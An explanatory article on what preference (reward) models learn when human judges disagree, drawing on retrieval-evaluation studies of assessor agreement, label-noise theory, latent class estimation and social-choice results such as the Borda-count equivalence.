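# What preference models learn when human judges disagree about the target concept

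## The question, and the measures needed to test it

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a program that scores a chatbot's replies by estimating how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads a request and two replies and picks the better reply. From many thousands of these choices, the model learns to score replies that nobody has compared. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

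The people who make these comparisons do not always agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a case from a public dataset in which a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply was 356 words long and worked through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style. The other was 53 words long and began by saying that it depends on personal preference. The labelers split, which can happen without anyone misreading the replies. Someone about to spend a month's savings might be glad of the list, while someone who asked in passing would find six headings about a necklace excessive.

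What does a model learn from many labels of this kind? It may learn to measure helpfulness, as its designers intended, or it may learn the tastes of the particular people they hired. It may also learn to give numbered lists higher scores for reasons no labeler would give. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) describes the field as implicitly assuming that annotators are noisy instruments that all measure a single quantity. If that is right, disagreement is measurement error, and enough labels will cancel most of it out. The necklace labels do not look much like measurement errors, though some other labels surely are.

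Search engine researchers have studied a version of this question for decades, and people who build reward models can borrow their experiments. Search engine researchers write "assessor" where people who work with preference data write "labeler" or "annotator"; "judge" covers all three.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a statistical model from 1952, named after Bradley and Terry, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the basis of the most common training objective. Write x for the request, A and B for two replies, and r(x, A) for the score of reply A. Then

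P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, therefore had to set the zero point themselves. They shifted the scores so that the answers written by their labelers averaged 0.

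Training needs a penalty for wrong predictions. For a single comparison it is

loss = −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The model is usually a language model whose final layer, which picks the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. To gather comparisons quickly, Ouyang and colleagues had each labeler rank between four and nine replies to the same request. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36.

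Nothing in the formula stands for the judge. The score depends on the request and the reply, and on nothing else. Suppose ten labelers compare the two necklace replies and seven choose the short one. The loss on this pair is lowest when the model gives the short reply a 70% chance, which means a lead of about 0.85. But the same 0.85 would come out if all ten thought the short reply better and each had a 30% chance of clicking the wrong button, and it would also come out if seven firmly wanted brevity and three firmly wanted detail. With one label from each person, that pair alone cannot separate the two stories. (Where judges do want different things, the score turns out to be related to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.)

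In practice, the training data seldom includes different judges' verdicts on the same comparison. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. A model trained on such data gets one person's verdict on necklaces and another person's on refried beans, and has to learn which features of the text predict winning across all the comparisons. In doing so, it can pick up the habits of particular judges.

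The formula also scores all replies to a request on a single scale, so if A leads B by a point and B leads C by a point, A must lead C by two. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert objects that human preferences meet none of the conditions that would justify this, because they drift during and after labeling, depend on how someone frames the choice, can be circular, and have several dimensions that a single number merges.

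### The retrieval counterpart

Researchers need a test collection to compare search systems. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, lists its parts as documents, questions and relevance judgments. The best-known collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992.

TREC's questions, called topics, are written descriptions of what someone wants to find. They are longer than the queries a person would type because they have to include the criteria for relevance. Topic 200, for instance, is for documents on how foreign textile imports have affected the US textile industry. Its narrative paragraph explains how to treat some hard cases. The effect may be good or bad, a change in the industry's methods or strategies counts, and "textile industry" includes raw materials, dyeing and research as well as finished cloth.

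In the classic procedure, NIST's assessors write roughly 50 topics. Universities and companies run each topic through their own search systems and return the top 1,000 documents. Nobody could read the whole collection for every topic, so for each topic NIST pools the top 100 documents from each system and removes the duplicates, as UMBC's *Test Collections* lecture slides describe. An assessor then reads the pool and marks each document relevant or not relevant. Documents outside the pool get no judgment and count as irrelevant. NIST uses these labels to score and rank the systems.

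Assessors use the working definition in NIST's *Data* (2000), under which a document is relevant if you would use information from it in a report on the topic. A single usable passage is enough, so an article on wool prices that mentions one mill changing its dyeing process because of cheap imports would count as relevant to topic 200. An article about a lobbying campaign against imports is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether lobbying is a strategy of the textile industry or just politics.

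TREC treats one person's judgment as final on that sort of question. NIST tries to have the person who wrote a topic judge its documents. That person is the primary assessor, and their labels are the official ones. A secondary assessor judges the same documents using only the topic's written statement. For the experiment in Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, NIST gave each topic from the fourth TREC one primary and two secondary assessors from a group of 14 people, so each topic had three sets of labels, including its author's.

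How much weight the topic author's judgement should carry is debatable, because a TREC assessor writes topics as a job and may not want the answers. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, avoided this problem by collecting searches that 20 people at the University of Sheffield had recently made or were about to make. These people served as the primary assessors, judging web pages for searches whose answers they wanted. For eight of the searches, five other participants judged the same pages from the written description.

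Newer collections leave more to the assessor's judgment. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) relabeled a 2019 TREC collection that has short queries and no narratives, so each assessor decides what the searcher wanted. Such queries are already quite close to chatbot prompts. Parry and colleagues treat one assessor's labels as no more correct than another's.

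### Measuring agreement

Suppose assessors A and B each judge the same 100 documents for one topic.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| A: not relevant | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two judges give the same label to 20 + 55 = 75 documents, a raw agreement of 75%. Agreement is lower among the 45 documents that at least one judge called relevant, because the other judge rejected 25 of them. Overlap measures this as the number of documents both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one calls relevant, which here is 20 / (20 + 15 + 10) = 0.44. Retrieval researchers like overlap because most documents are irrelevant to most topics, and judges easily agree about those.

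Cohen's kappa deals with cheap agreement in another way, by subtracting what chance would produce. A calls 35% of the documents relevant and B calls 30% relevant. If they handed out labels at those rates without reading, they would both say "relevant" on 0.35 × 0.30 = 10.5% of documents and both say "not relevant" on 0.65 × 0.70 = 45.5%, which makes 56% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

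kappa = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Overlap and kappa treat the two judges the same. Recall and precision require taking one judge's labels as the standard, and that choice has to be based on information outside the table. If A wrote the topic, for example, one can grade B against A's labels. B found 20 of A's 35 relevant documents, a recall of 0.57, and 20 of the 30 documents B picked were relevant by A's labels, a precision of 0.67. Grading A against B's labels swaps the two figures.

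All of these numbers also depend on which documents are included. Adding 900 documents that both judges easily reject would raise raw agreement to 97.5% and kappa to 0.60, but overlap would stay at 0.44 and the judges would still disagree about the same 25 documents. Kappa can also be misleadingly low. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone's preferences, had two annotators check 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly 0, because an annotator who accepts everything would agree that often without looking at the pairs. Kappa is hard to interpret without the counts behind it.

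The arithmetic is simpler for preference labels. Overlap has no counterpart, because neither of the two replies is the "relevant" one. If the replies appear in random order and labelers cannot choose a tie, chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. Two labelers who agree on 75% of comparisons therefore have a kappa of about 0.5.

The last measure, Kendall's tau, compares two rankings of the same systems. It is the number of pairs the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five systems make ten pairs. If A's labels rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and B's labels rank them 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, nine pairs match and one does not, so tau = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. With twenty systems there are 190 pairs, and swapping two neighbors leaves tau at 0.99. A swap at the top lowers tau as much as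 a swap at the bottom, although people who want to know which system is best will care far more about the swap at the top.

Tau can be high even when kappa is low. If B's odd judgments help and hurt every system about equally, they cancel in the averages and the ranking holds. That may be good enough for a test collection, whose purpose is to rank systems. But Jha points out that reward models train on the individual labels, so a stable ranking gives no assurance about those models.

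### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose judge A has authority over the concept and judge B supplies the training labels. B agrees with A on 75% of documents. A model is trained on B's labels, then tested on new documents that both A and B have judged.

The model may have learned the intended concept, meaning what the person or body with authority over the task wanted the labels to measure. In that case it should match A more often than B does, for example on 80 documents compared with B's 75. A model trained on B's labels can do this if B's departures from A are mostly random errors, such as slips of attention, because nothing in the documents predicts those errors and the model can't learn them.

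B's departures may also have a pattern. Perhaps B marks anything about import tariffs as relevant to topic 200 and A does not. Features of the document predict that disagreement, so a model trained on B's labels can learn it as readily as it learns the topic. Such a model has learned a pattern specific to B, and it should predict B's labels on new documents better than A's or a third judge's. The same test applies to a group of labelers, whose judgments the model should predict better than those of people who did not label its training data.

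Or the model may have learned an artifact, a pattern that comes from how the data were collected or learned and that no judge would name as the criterion. For example, most of the long replies in a dataset might come from a newer, more accurate chatbot. Labelers choose them because they are accurate, but the model learns to give longer replies higher scores. Its scores should then rise with length even when the extra length doesn't improve the reply, which one can check by padding a reply with empty sentences and scoring it again. Other choices in data collection also affect what the model learns. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper, kept only comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so a model trained on its data saw few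 close calls.

The same feature can belong to different categories. In the necklace case, some labelers want a shorter answer and would say so, so rewarding brevity is a judge-specific pattern. It would be an artifact only if nobody would defend it. One model can also have learned all three things, in different proportions for different kinds of request.

Comparing two agreement figures is also complicated because judges differ in care as well as in opinion. If A and B share exactly the same concept but A labels slowly and B labels in a hurry, a model trained on A will match A better than it matches B because B's labels contain more slips. The difference will look like a judge-specific pattern. To address this, researchers can train a second model on B and test both models against both judges. If each model predicts its own judge better than the other model does, carelessness cannot explain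 the result. Reward models also usually start as language models already trained on a great deal of text, so a model trained on B that predicts A well may owe some of its success to that earlier training rather than to B's labels.

### Who has authority over the concept

All of this assumes that someone can fill the role of A. For a TREC topic, the person who wrote the request and the criteria, and then read the documents, can do so. The word "helpful" has no such author. Labelers usually judge requests from strangers using guidelines that a company wrote.

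Even the meaning of a request can be unclear. In another comparison from Zhang and colleagues, the user tells the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One reply introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other only prints a command prompt. The labelers had to guess which of these the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip very unclear requests. They acknowledge that a labeler's reading may differ from what the user meant.

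Bai and colleagues avoided this difficulty. Their crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the chatbot and then chose between two replies, which puts each of them in roughly the position of a primary assessor, although the need behind the message was invented. Bai and colleagues also mostly let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which of two replies they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present a more personal reply as the better one. Each participant is the authority on that question, but combining 87 people's preferences does not produce an authoritative judgment about a shared concept, and a reward model trained on all of them still gives each reply only one score.

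Even when the user's meaning is known, it can be unclear which reply is better, because developers want replies to be true and harmless as well as welcome, and these aims conflict. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training labels, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations. It is unclear which of these was the intended concept, and a model that had learned the training concept perfectly would still score lower than it could in the evaluation.

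Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers have to decide what labelers are for before they can say what counts as a good label, and distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, labelers answer as the designers would, so the designers may overrule them at will. Under evidence, labelers help to establish something independent of the designers, such as a fact (is this statement true?) or the views of a community (would people here find this offensive?). Under authority, labelers are a representative sample of the public and their decision binds the designers, somewhat as a small legislature's would. Coyne reads the InstructGPT project as mainly extension and the Anthropic project as evidence. Coyne also suspects that many labelers cannot tell which role they have, since labelers told to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful,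 and harmless" still don't know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. Some of the disagreement in preference data may come simply from this confusion about roles.

Each of these readings changes what an experimenter can use in place of A. Under extension, the designers can label a few hundred comparisons themselves and use those labels in place of a primary assessor's. Outsiders can rarely repeat this because, as Lambert notes, labs normally keep their labeling instructions private. Where the target is a fact, a reference book or a proof can replace A, and agreement between labelers is at least a sign that they are converging on something. Where the target is what a population thinks, or where the labelers have the authority, Coyne holds that agreement measures are inappropriate. If a representative group splits 70 to 30 over the necklace replies, none of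 its members has made a mistake, and a low kappa only describes how divided the group is.

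## Theory: when a model averages out judges' errors and when it copies them

Even when there is a right answer, how often judges agree does not determine what a model learns from them. Suppose two judges each label a large set of documents for topic 200. Half of the documents are relevant, and each judge mislabels 25% of the set.

If each judge's errors are random and independent of the other's, the two agree when both are right (0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of documents) or both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%). They therefore agree on 62.5% of documents, a kappa of only 0.25. A model trained on enough of these labels can still be right about every document, because three quarters of the labels on any kind of document are correct and nothing in the text predicts which ones are wrong. Yet it will match only 75% of either judge's new labels, because the other 25% are wrong.

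Now suppose both judges are wrong about the same 25% of documents, all those about import tariffs. They agree on every label, but the model is trained on the wrong label for every tariff document and learns to mislabel them.

| | Random slips | Same error on tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the judges | 62.5% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 1 |
| Model's match with the judges' new labels | 75% | 100% |
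| Model's match with the truth | 100% | 75% |

Someone who had only the labels would see better agreement and better test results in the right-hand column and pick the worse model. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017), which tested classifiers against TREC 4 assessors and a state archivist, similarly argues that comparing a nearly perfect search system with fallible labels mostly measures how well the system reproduces the labels' flaws. No system can reproduce random flaws, and a system can reproduce systematic ones only if it has similar flaws itself.

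### The majority within each kind of item

A model follows the majority of the labels for each kind of item it can recognize, which explains both columns. Errors average out if they are a minority of the labels for that kind of item and the model has seen enough examples. With a 25% error rate, the majority of three labels is wrong 16% of the time, the majority of 11 labels 3% of the time, and the majority of 21 labels 0.6% of the time. Those 21 labels can belong to 21 different documents, as long as the model recognizes the documents as the same kind, which is why preference data can work with only one label per comparison.

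A model can average out judges' errors even when the error rate varies between kinds of items. If judges find dyeing patents confusing and get 45% of them wrong, a model with enough data will still get them right, but if judges get 55% wrong, the model will get them all wrong.

An error therefore counts as random if the text can't predict it, whatever its cause. Suppose one labeler in five is in a hurry and clicks without reading. Those clicks split evenly between the two replies and cancel out. If these labelers instead always click the longer reply, the model learns to favor length, and their clicks decide the result wherever the careful labelers are nearly split.

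A reward model learns the size of the majority as well as its direction, as with the 0.85-point lead in the necklace example. If 25% of labels are slips and every attentive judge can tell which reply is better, that reply's lead is 1.1 points whether it is slightly better or far better. Random slips can therefore distort the gaps between the replies' scores even when they leave the order intact.

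### Simulating the two kinds of error

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), compared the two kinds of error in simulations where they knew the right answers. Many of the computational linguists they were writing for thought a kappa of 0.8 guaranteed good labels and anything from 0.67 up was tolerable. The 0.8 threshold came from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who had meant it for correlations between hand-coded variables, and only where disagreement was random.

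Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature that could take five values and a true label chosen from five. They corrupted the labels as a human coder might, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000. They scored the network against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real experimenter has, and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 versions of the coded data, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

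When the simulated coder made random errors, the network was more accurate on the true labels than on the corrupted ones, and it could ignore the errors even at very low kappas. When the coder instead overused the rarest label, the network was more accurate on the corrupted labels than on the true ones below a certain kappa, because it overused the same label and so matched the corrupted test labels. This threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the true label very strongly. It fell within the range that linguists accepted when the link was moderate or strong, and it could be above 0.8 when the link was weak.

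The majority rule explains why the strength of the link matters (with five labels, the "majority" is just the most common label). If the link is weak, 25% of the items with a given feature value might truly have the most common label and 17% the rare one. A coder who moves a tenth of all the other items into the rare category changes those shares to 22.5% and 25.3%, and the network switches to the rare label. If the link is strong and the true shares are 60% and 10%, the same habit changes them to 54% and 19%, and the network's answer stays right. Judges' habits should thus do the most damage where the text gives the least evidence about the right answer, as seems to happen in close calls between two decent chatbot replies.

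Reidsma and Carletta propose checking for patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagreed and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If one coder tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, the test will show an association. They warn that finding no association does not rule out other patterns. The check is no use for preference comparisons without ties, because with only two labels, one judge's choice on a disputed pair determines the other's. One can still test whether some property of the replies, such as which is longer, predicts which judge chose which reply.

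### When the difficult items spoil the easy ones

Real judges are probably more likely to make mistakes on some items than on others. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), assume that all judges label easy items alike, but that each judge labels hard items by flipping their own, possibly biased, coin.

Some hard items will look easy because the judges' coin flips happen to match. Suppose two judges agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with both categories equally common, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Two coins differ half the time, so the 100 disagreements imply that coin flips decided about 200 items, and that about 100 of the 900 agreements are luck. At 95% confidence, the number could be as high as 125, or nearly 14% of the agreements. Now suppose five judges are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items. Kappa is only about 0.64, but the agreed labels are cleaner.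 Five fair coins match just once in 16 tries, and Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that at most 5% of the unanimous labels are luck.

This method finds luck and nothing else. Judges who share a mistake about tariffs never disagree, so all their documents would pass as easy.

Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, then asked whether random labels on hard items can make a model wrong about easy ones. Under the majority rule they should not, provided the model can treat each kind of item separately, but many models can't. For example, a model might decide relevance to topic 200 by a single threshold on how often a document mentions imports. Documents with few mentions are clearly irrelevant, those with a moderate number are clearly relevant, and those with many are general trade reports that split the judges evenly. The voted perceptron, a learning algorithm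 then common in language processing, shifts its threshold whenever it gets a training label wrong. Each "not relevant" label on a trade report pushes the threshold up by a large step, so documents with a moderate number of mentions end up below it and are misclassified as irrelevant.

For a worst-case arrangement of this kind, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov prove that the voted perceptron can misclassify a constant share of easy items no matter how much data it has, although their proof simplifies the algorithm's behavior. A learner that minimized the number of wrong labels would be safer. Its worst-case error rate on easy items shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the dataset's size. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, they could not rule out errors on about 1% of the easy ones. Nobody can compute that minimum for large datasets, so practical learners minimize a substitute,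 such as the logistic loss used in reward models. The proof does not cover logistic loss, and large neural networks can draw much more flexible boundaries than a single threshold, so it is unclear how much of this problem carries over to reward models.

### How a model can beat the judge it imitates

When judges' errors are random, a model trained on their labels is right more often than they are. Psychologists found this effect in real experts long ago. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalyzed the ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had given 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses.

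Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. The gain was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When the formulas were fitted to a seventh of the profiles and tested on the remaining patients, they still predicted better in 79% of the comparisons.

Goldberg also gives the condition for it to happen. Let Re be how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, G how closely the psychologist's formula tracks that best sum, and Rs how well the formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings. C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, so it captures any valid insight that a weighted sum misses. Then the correlations with the diagnosis are

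formula: G × Re

psychologist: G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

For the typical psychologist, Re was 0.46, G was 0.68, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula scores 0.31. The psychologist loses 0.07 through inconsistency and regains about 0.05 through insight, ending up slightly below the formula.

When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, the advantage of using a formula disappeared. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a formula fitted to it correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove, and it still lost the psychologists' insight.

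Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives Goldberg's count as 26 instead of 25. A more serious problem he raises is that the formulas may succeed because weighted sums of sensible variables work well, whatever the weights. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, tested this by drawing weights at random, keeping only the right signs. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas averaged a correlation of 0.30, against 0.31 for the formulas that imitated psychologists and 0.34 for equal weights. In a study where students predicted other students' grades, the judges' own predictions had a correlation of 0.33, against 0.51 for random weights, 0.50 for imitation and 0.60 for equal weights.

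So when a model outperforms its judge, some or nearly all of its success may come from the model's form and the choice of inputs, rather than from extracting the judge's concept from the noise. The same doubt applies to reward models because they were first trained as language models.

Imitation also has limits. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information means, a model of them will weight it wrongly. A model's form may also fail to capture what the judge knows. Dawes reports a study by Libby in which loan officers classified 60 firms as solvent or soon to be bankrupt. The officers got 74% right, and formulas imitating them got 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers they imitated.

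### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Goldberg could compare psychologists with formulas because he could check both against the hospitals' diagnoses. Usually there is no such answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without one, from the pattern of agreement among several judges. Statisticians call this latent class estimation, because each item's true class is latent, or hidden.

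In a small example, three judges answer yes/no questions, half of which have yes as the correct answer. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions. Judges 1 and 3 agree on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%.

Now forget the accuracies and keep only the agreements. Define a judge's edge as twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. With independent errors, twice the agreement of any two judges, minus one, equals the product of their edges. So

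edge 1 × edge 2 = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48

edge 1 × edge 3 = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

edge 2 × edge 3 = 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives the square of edge 1: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Edge 1 is therefore 0.8, and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. The other edges are 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two judges' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

A square root can also be negative. Edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 fit the agreements equally well, and would mean that the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the data cannot rule out these negative edges, so one has to assume that at least one particular judge is better than chance.

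In real data, categories are usually unbalanced, and judges tend to miss relevant items more often than they mark irrelevant ones as relevant, or the reverse. The usual way to estimate each judge's error rates starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It calculates the error rates from those answers, uses them to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why this takes at least three judges. With two judges, there are five unknowns (two error rates each, plus the share of true positives) but only three independent numbers in the data. With three judges, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

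Knowing the judges' accuracies may not improve the labels much. In the example, if judge 1 says yes and the other two say no, the probability of yes is 49%, so the majority vote is still slightly more likely to be right. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (2022), Shin and Schoenauer Sebag trained classifiers on about 380,000 tweets labeled for mild abuse. Dawid-Skene labels gave no significant improvement over majority votes, but the test labels were also majority votes, which gave the simpler method an advantage.

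### What a shared bias does to the estimate

The whole calculation depends on conditional independence, which means that once you know the true answer, knowing one judge's error doesn't help you predict another's. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) argues that this assumption is often too simple and replaces it with a neural network that allows for some dependence between judges' errors.

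Suppose judge 1 is still 90% accurate, but judges 2 and 3 are each 70% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because the same supervisor trained them. Judge 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of questions, and they always agree with each other. The calculation now estimates judge 1's accuracy at 66% and the other two judges' at 100%, so the estimated answers match the pair's answers even though judge 1 is the most accurate.

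The problem is harder still when all three judges share the bias. Suppose they all use the same wrong concept, which gives the wrong answer to a quarter of the questions, and make independent slips in applying it at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The pairs of judges still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, so the calculation still returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But these figures now measure how accurately each judge applies the wrong concept. Their accuracies on the right concept are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Adding more questions, or more judges with the same bias, would not help.

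Walter and Irwig's example illustrates this ambiguity. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. By the latent class estimate, readers 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of true cases, while reader 2 missed 36% and raised more false alarms. Reader 2 may be less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that this reader may instead have used different criteria, or that readers 1 and 3 may have made correlated errors. With three judges, fitting the model uses all the degrees of freedom in the data and leaves none to test it, whereas a fourth judge would leave six.

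Most preference data do not allow even this, because a comparison with only one label has no agreement to analyze. A small set of authoritative labels would help more, because one can use it to measure each judge's error rates directly. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that correcting for known error rates does not require independent judges. But it generally requires the rates to be the same for all items with the same true answer, and a judge who errs only on tariffs breaks that condition too.

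Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every item has one true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. The method treated legitimate disagreement between raters as incompetence, and its estimates concentrated on "unsafe".

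## Theory: what one score converges to when judges hold different concepts

Reward model training does not need a true answer for each item, and it produces a definite ranking even when judges want different things. But that ranking can contradict the majority's preference, even with unlimited data, because the model fits all the comparisons with one score per reply.

Suppose the necklace question gets three replies. A is one sentence, B is a paragraph and C is a long numbered list. 55% of judges like brevity and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 45% want some detail and prefer even the list to a single sentence, so they rank them B, C, A. Each judge compares one random pair without error, and nobody records who judged what.

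| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sentence) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (paragraph) | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C (list) | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons ranks the replies B, A, C. No judge ranks them in that order, and most judges prefer A to B. The model's ranking matches each group's on two of the three pairs.

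### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Here it is the judge's taste for brevity. It could also be a slip of attention, or the criterion the judge was applying, as when developers merge comparisons labeled for helpfulness with comparisons labeled for harmlessness. Context is hidden only if the model cannot infer it from the text. In Anthropic's public dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness half are attempts to provoke bad behavior, so models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had a language model relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion.

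They prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry loss orders replies by their Borda count:

Borda(y) = the average, over the replies y′ in the set, of P(y preferred to y′).

The Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. With 100 judges, B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45, the same order as their average win rates.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, gives a short proof that sorting replies by score produces the same order as sorting them by average win rate. When one reply's score is raised slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the gap between that reply's predicted average win rate and its real one. At the minimum of the loss, this gap must be zero for every reply. If two replies have different scores, the one with the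 higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so its predicted average is higher, and its real average must be higher too. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found in 1929 that the predicted and real averages match, when he was working out how to score tournaments.

In the example, the loss is lowest when B is 0.53 points above A and A is 0.99 points above C. The model then predicts that A beats B 37% of the time and beats C 73% of the time. Both are far from the true 55%, but their average is right. No set of scores could do better on every pair, because A would have to be slightly above both B and C while B was far above C.

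### When the theorem holds

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, known as regularization, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum. For example, if the data contained only B and C, every judge would choose B, and the loss would keep falling as the gap between their scores grew. The penalty keeps the gap finite without changing the order of the scores.

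Halpern and colleagues relax the sampling condition so that some replies can appear more often than others, provided that both replies in a pair come independently from the same distribution. The result can fail when pairs are not sampled this way. Suppose the data include equal numbers of A–B and B–C comparisons but no A–C comparisons. B still wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, but the model can now fit A's narrow lead over B, so it ranks A first.

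*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, minimizing the loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real vote shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fit can be perfect only if the odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. In the example, the odds of A beating B are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and B always beats C. A perfect fit would therefore require infinite odds of A beating C, but the actual odds are only 1.22.

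Real reward models also cannot set each reply's score independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so adjusting the model to raise one reply's score changes the scores of many others. If scores could be set independently, a reply that every judge prefers to another would always score higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Comparisons between other replies can dominate the fit so much that the reply every judge prefers gets the lower score. The proof uses a specially constructed set of replies and does not show how often this happens in practice.

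### The choice of alternatives

If developers delete C from the data, the model fits only the 55–45 split between A and B and puts A first by 0.2 points, even though no judge has changed their mind about either.

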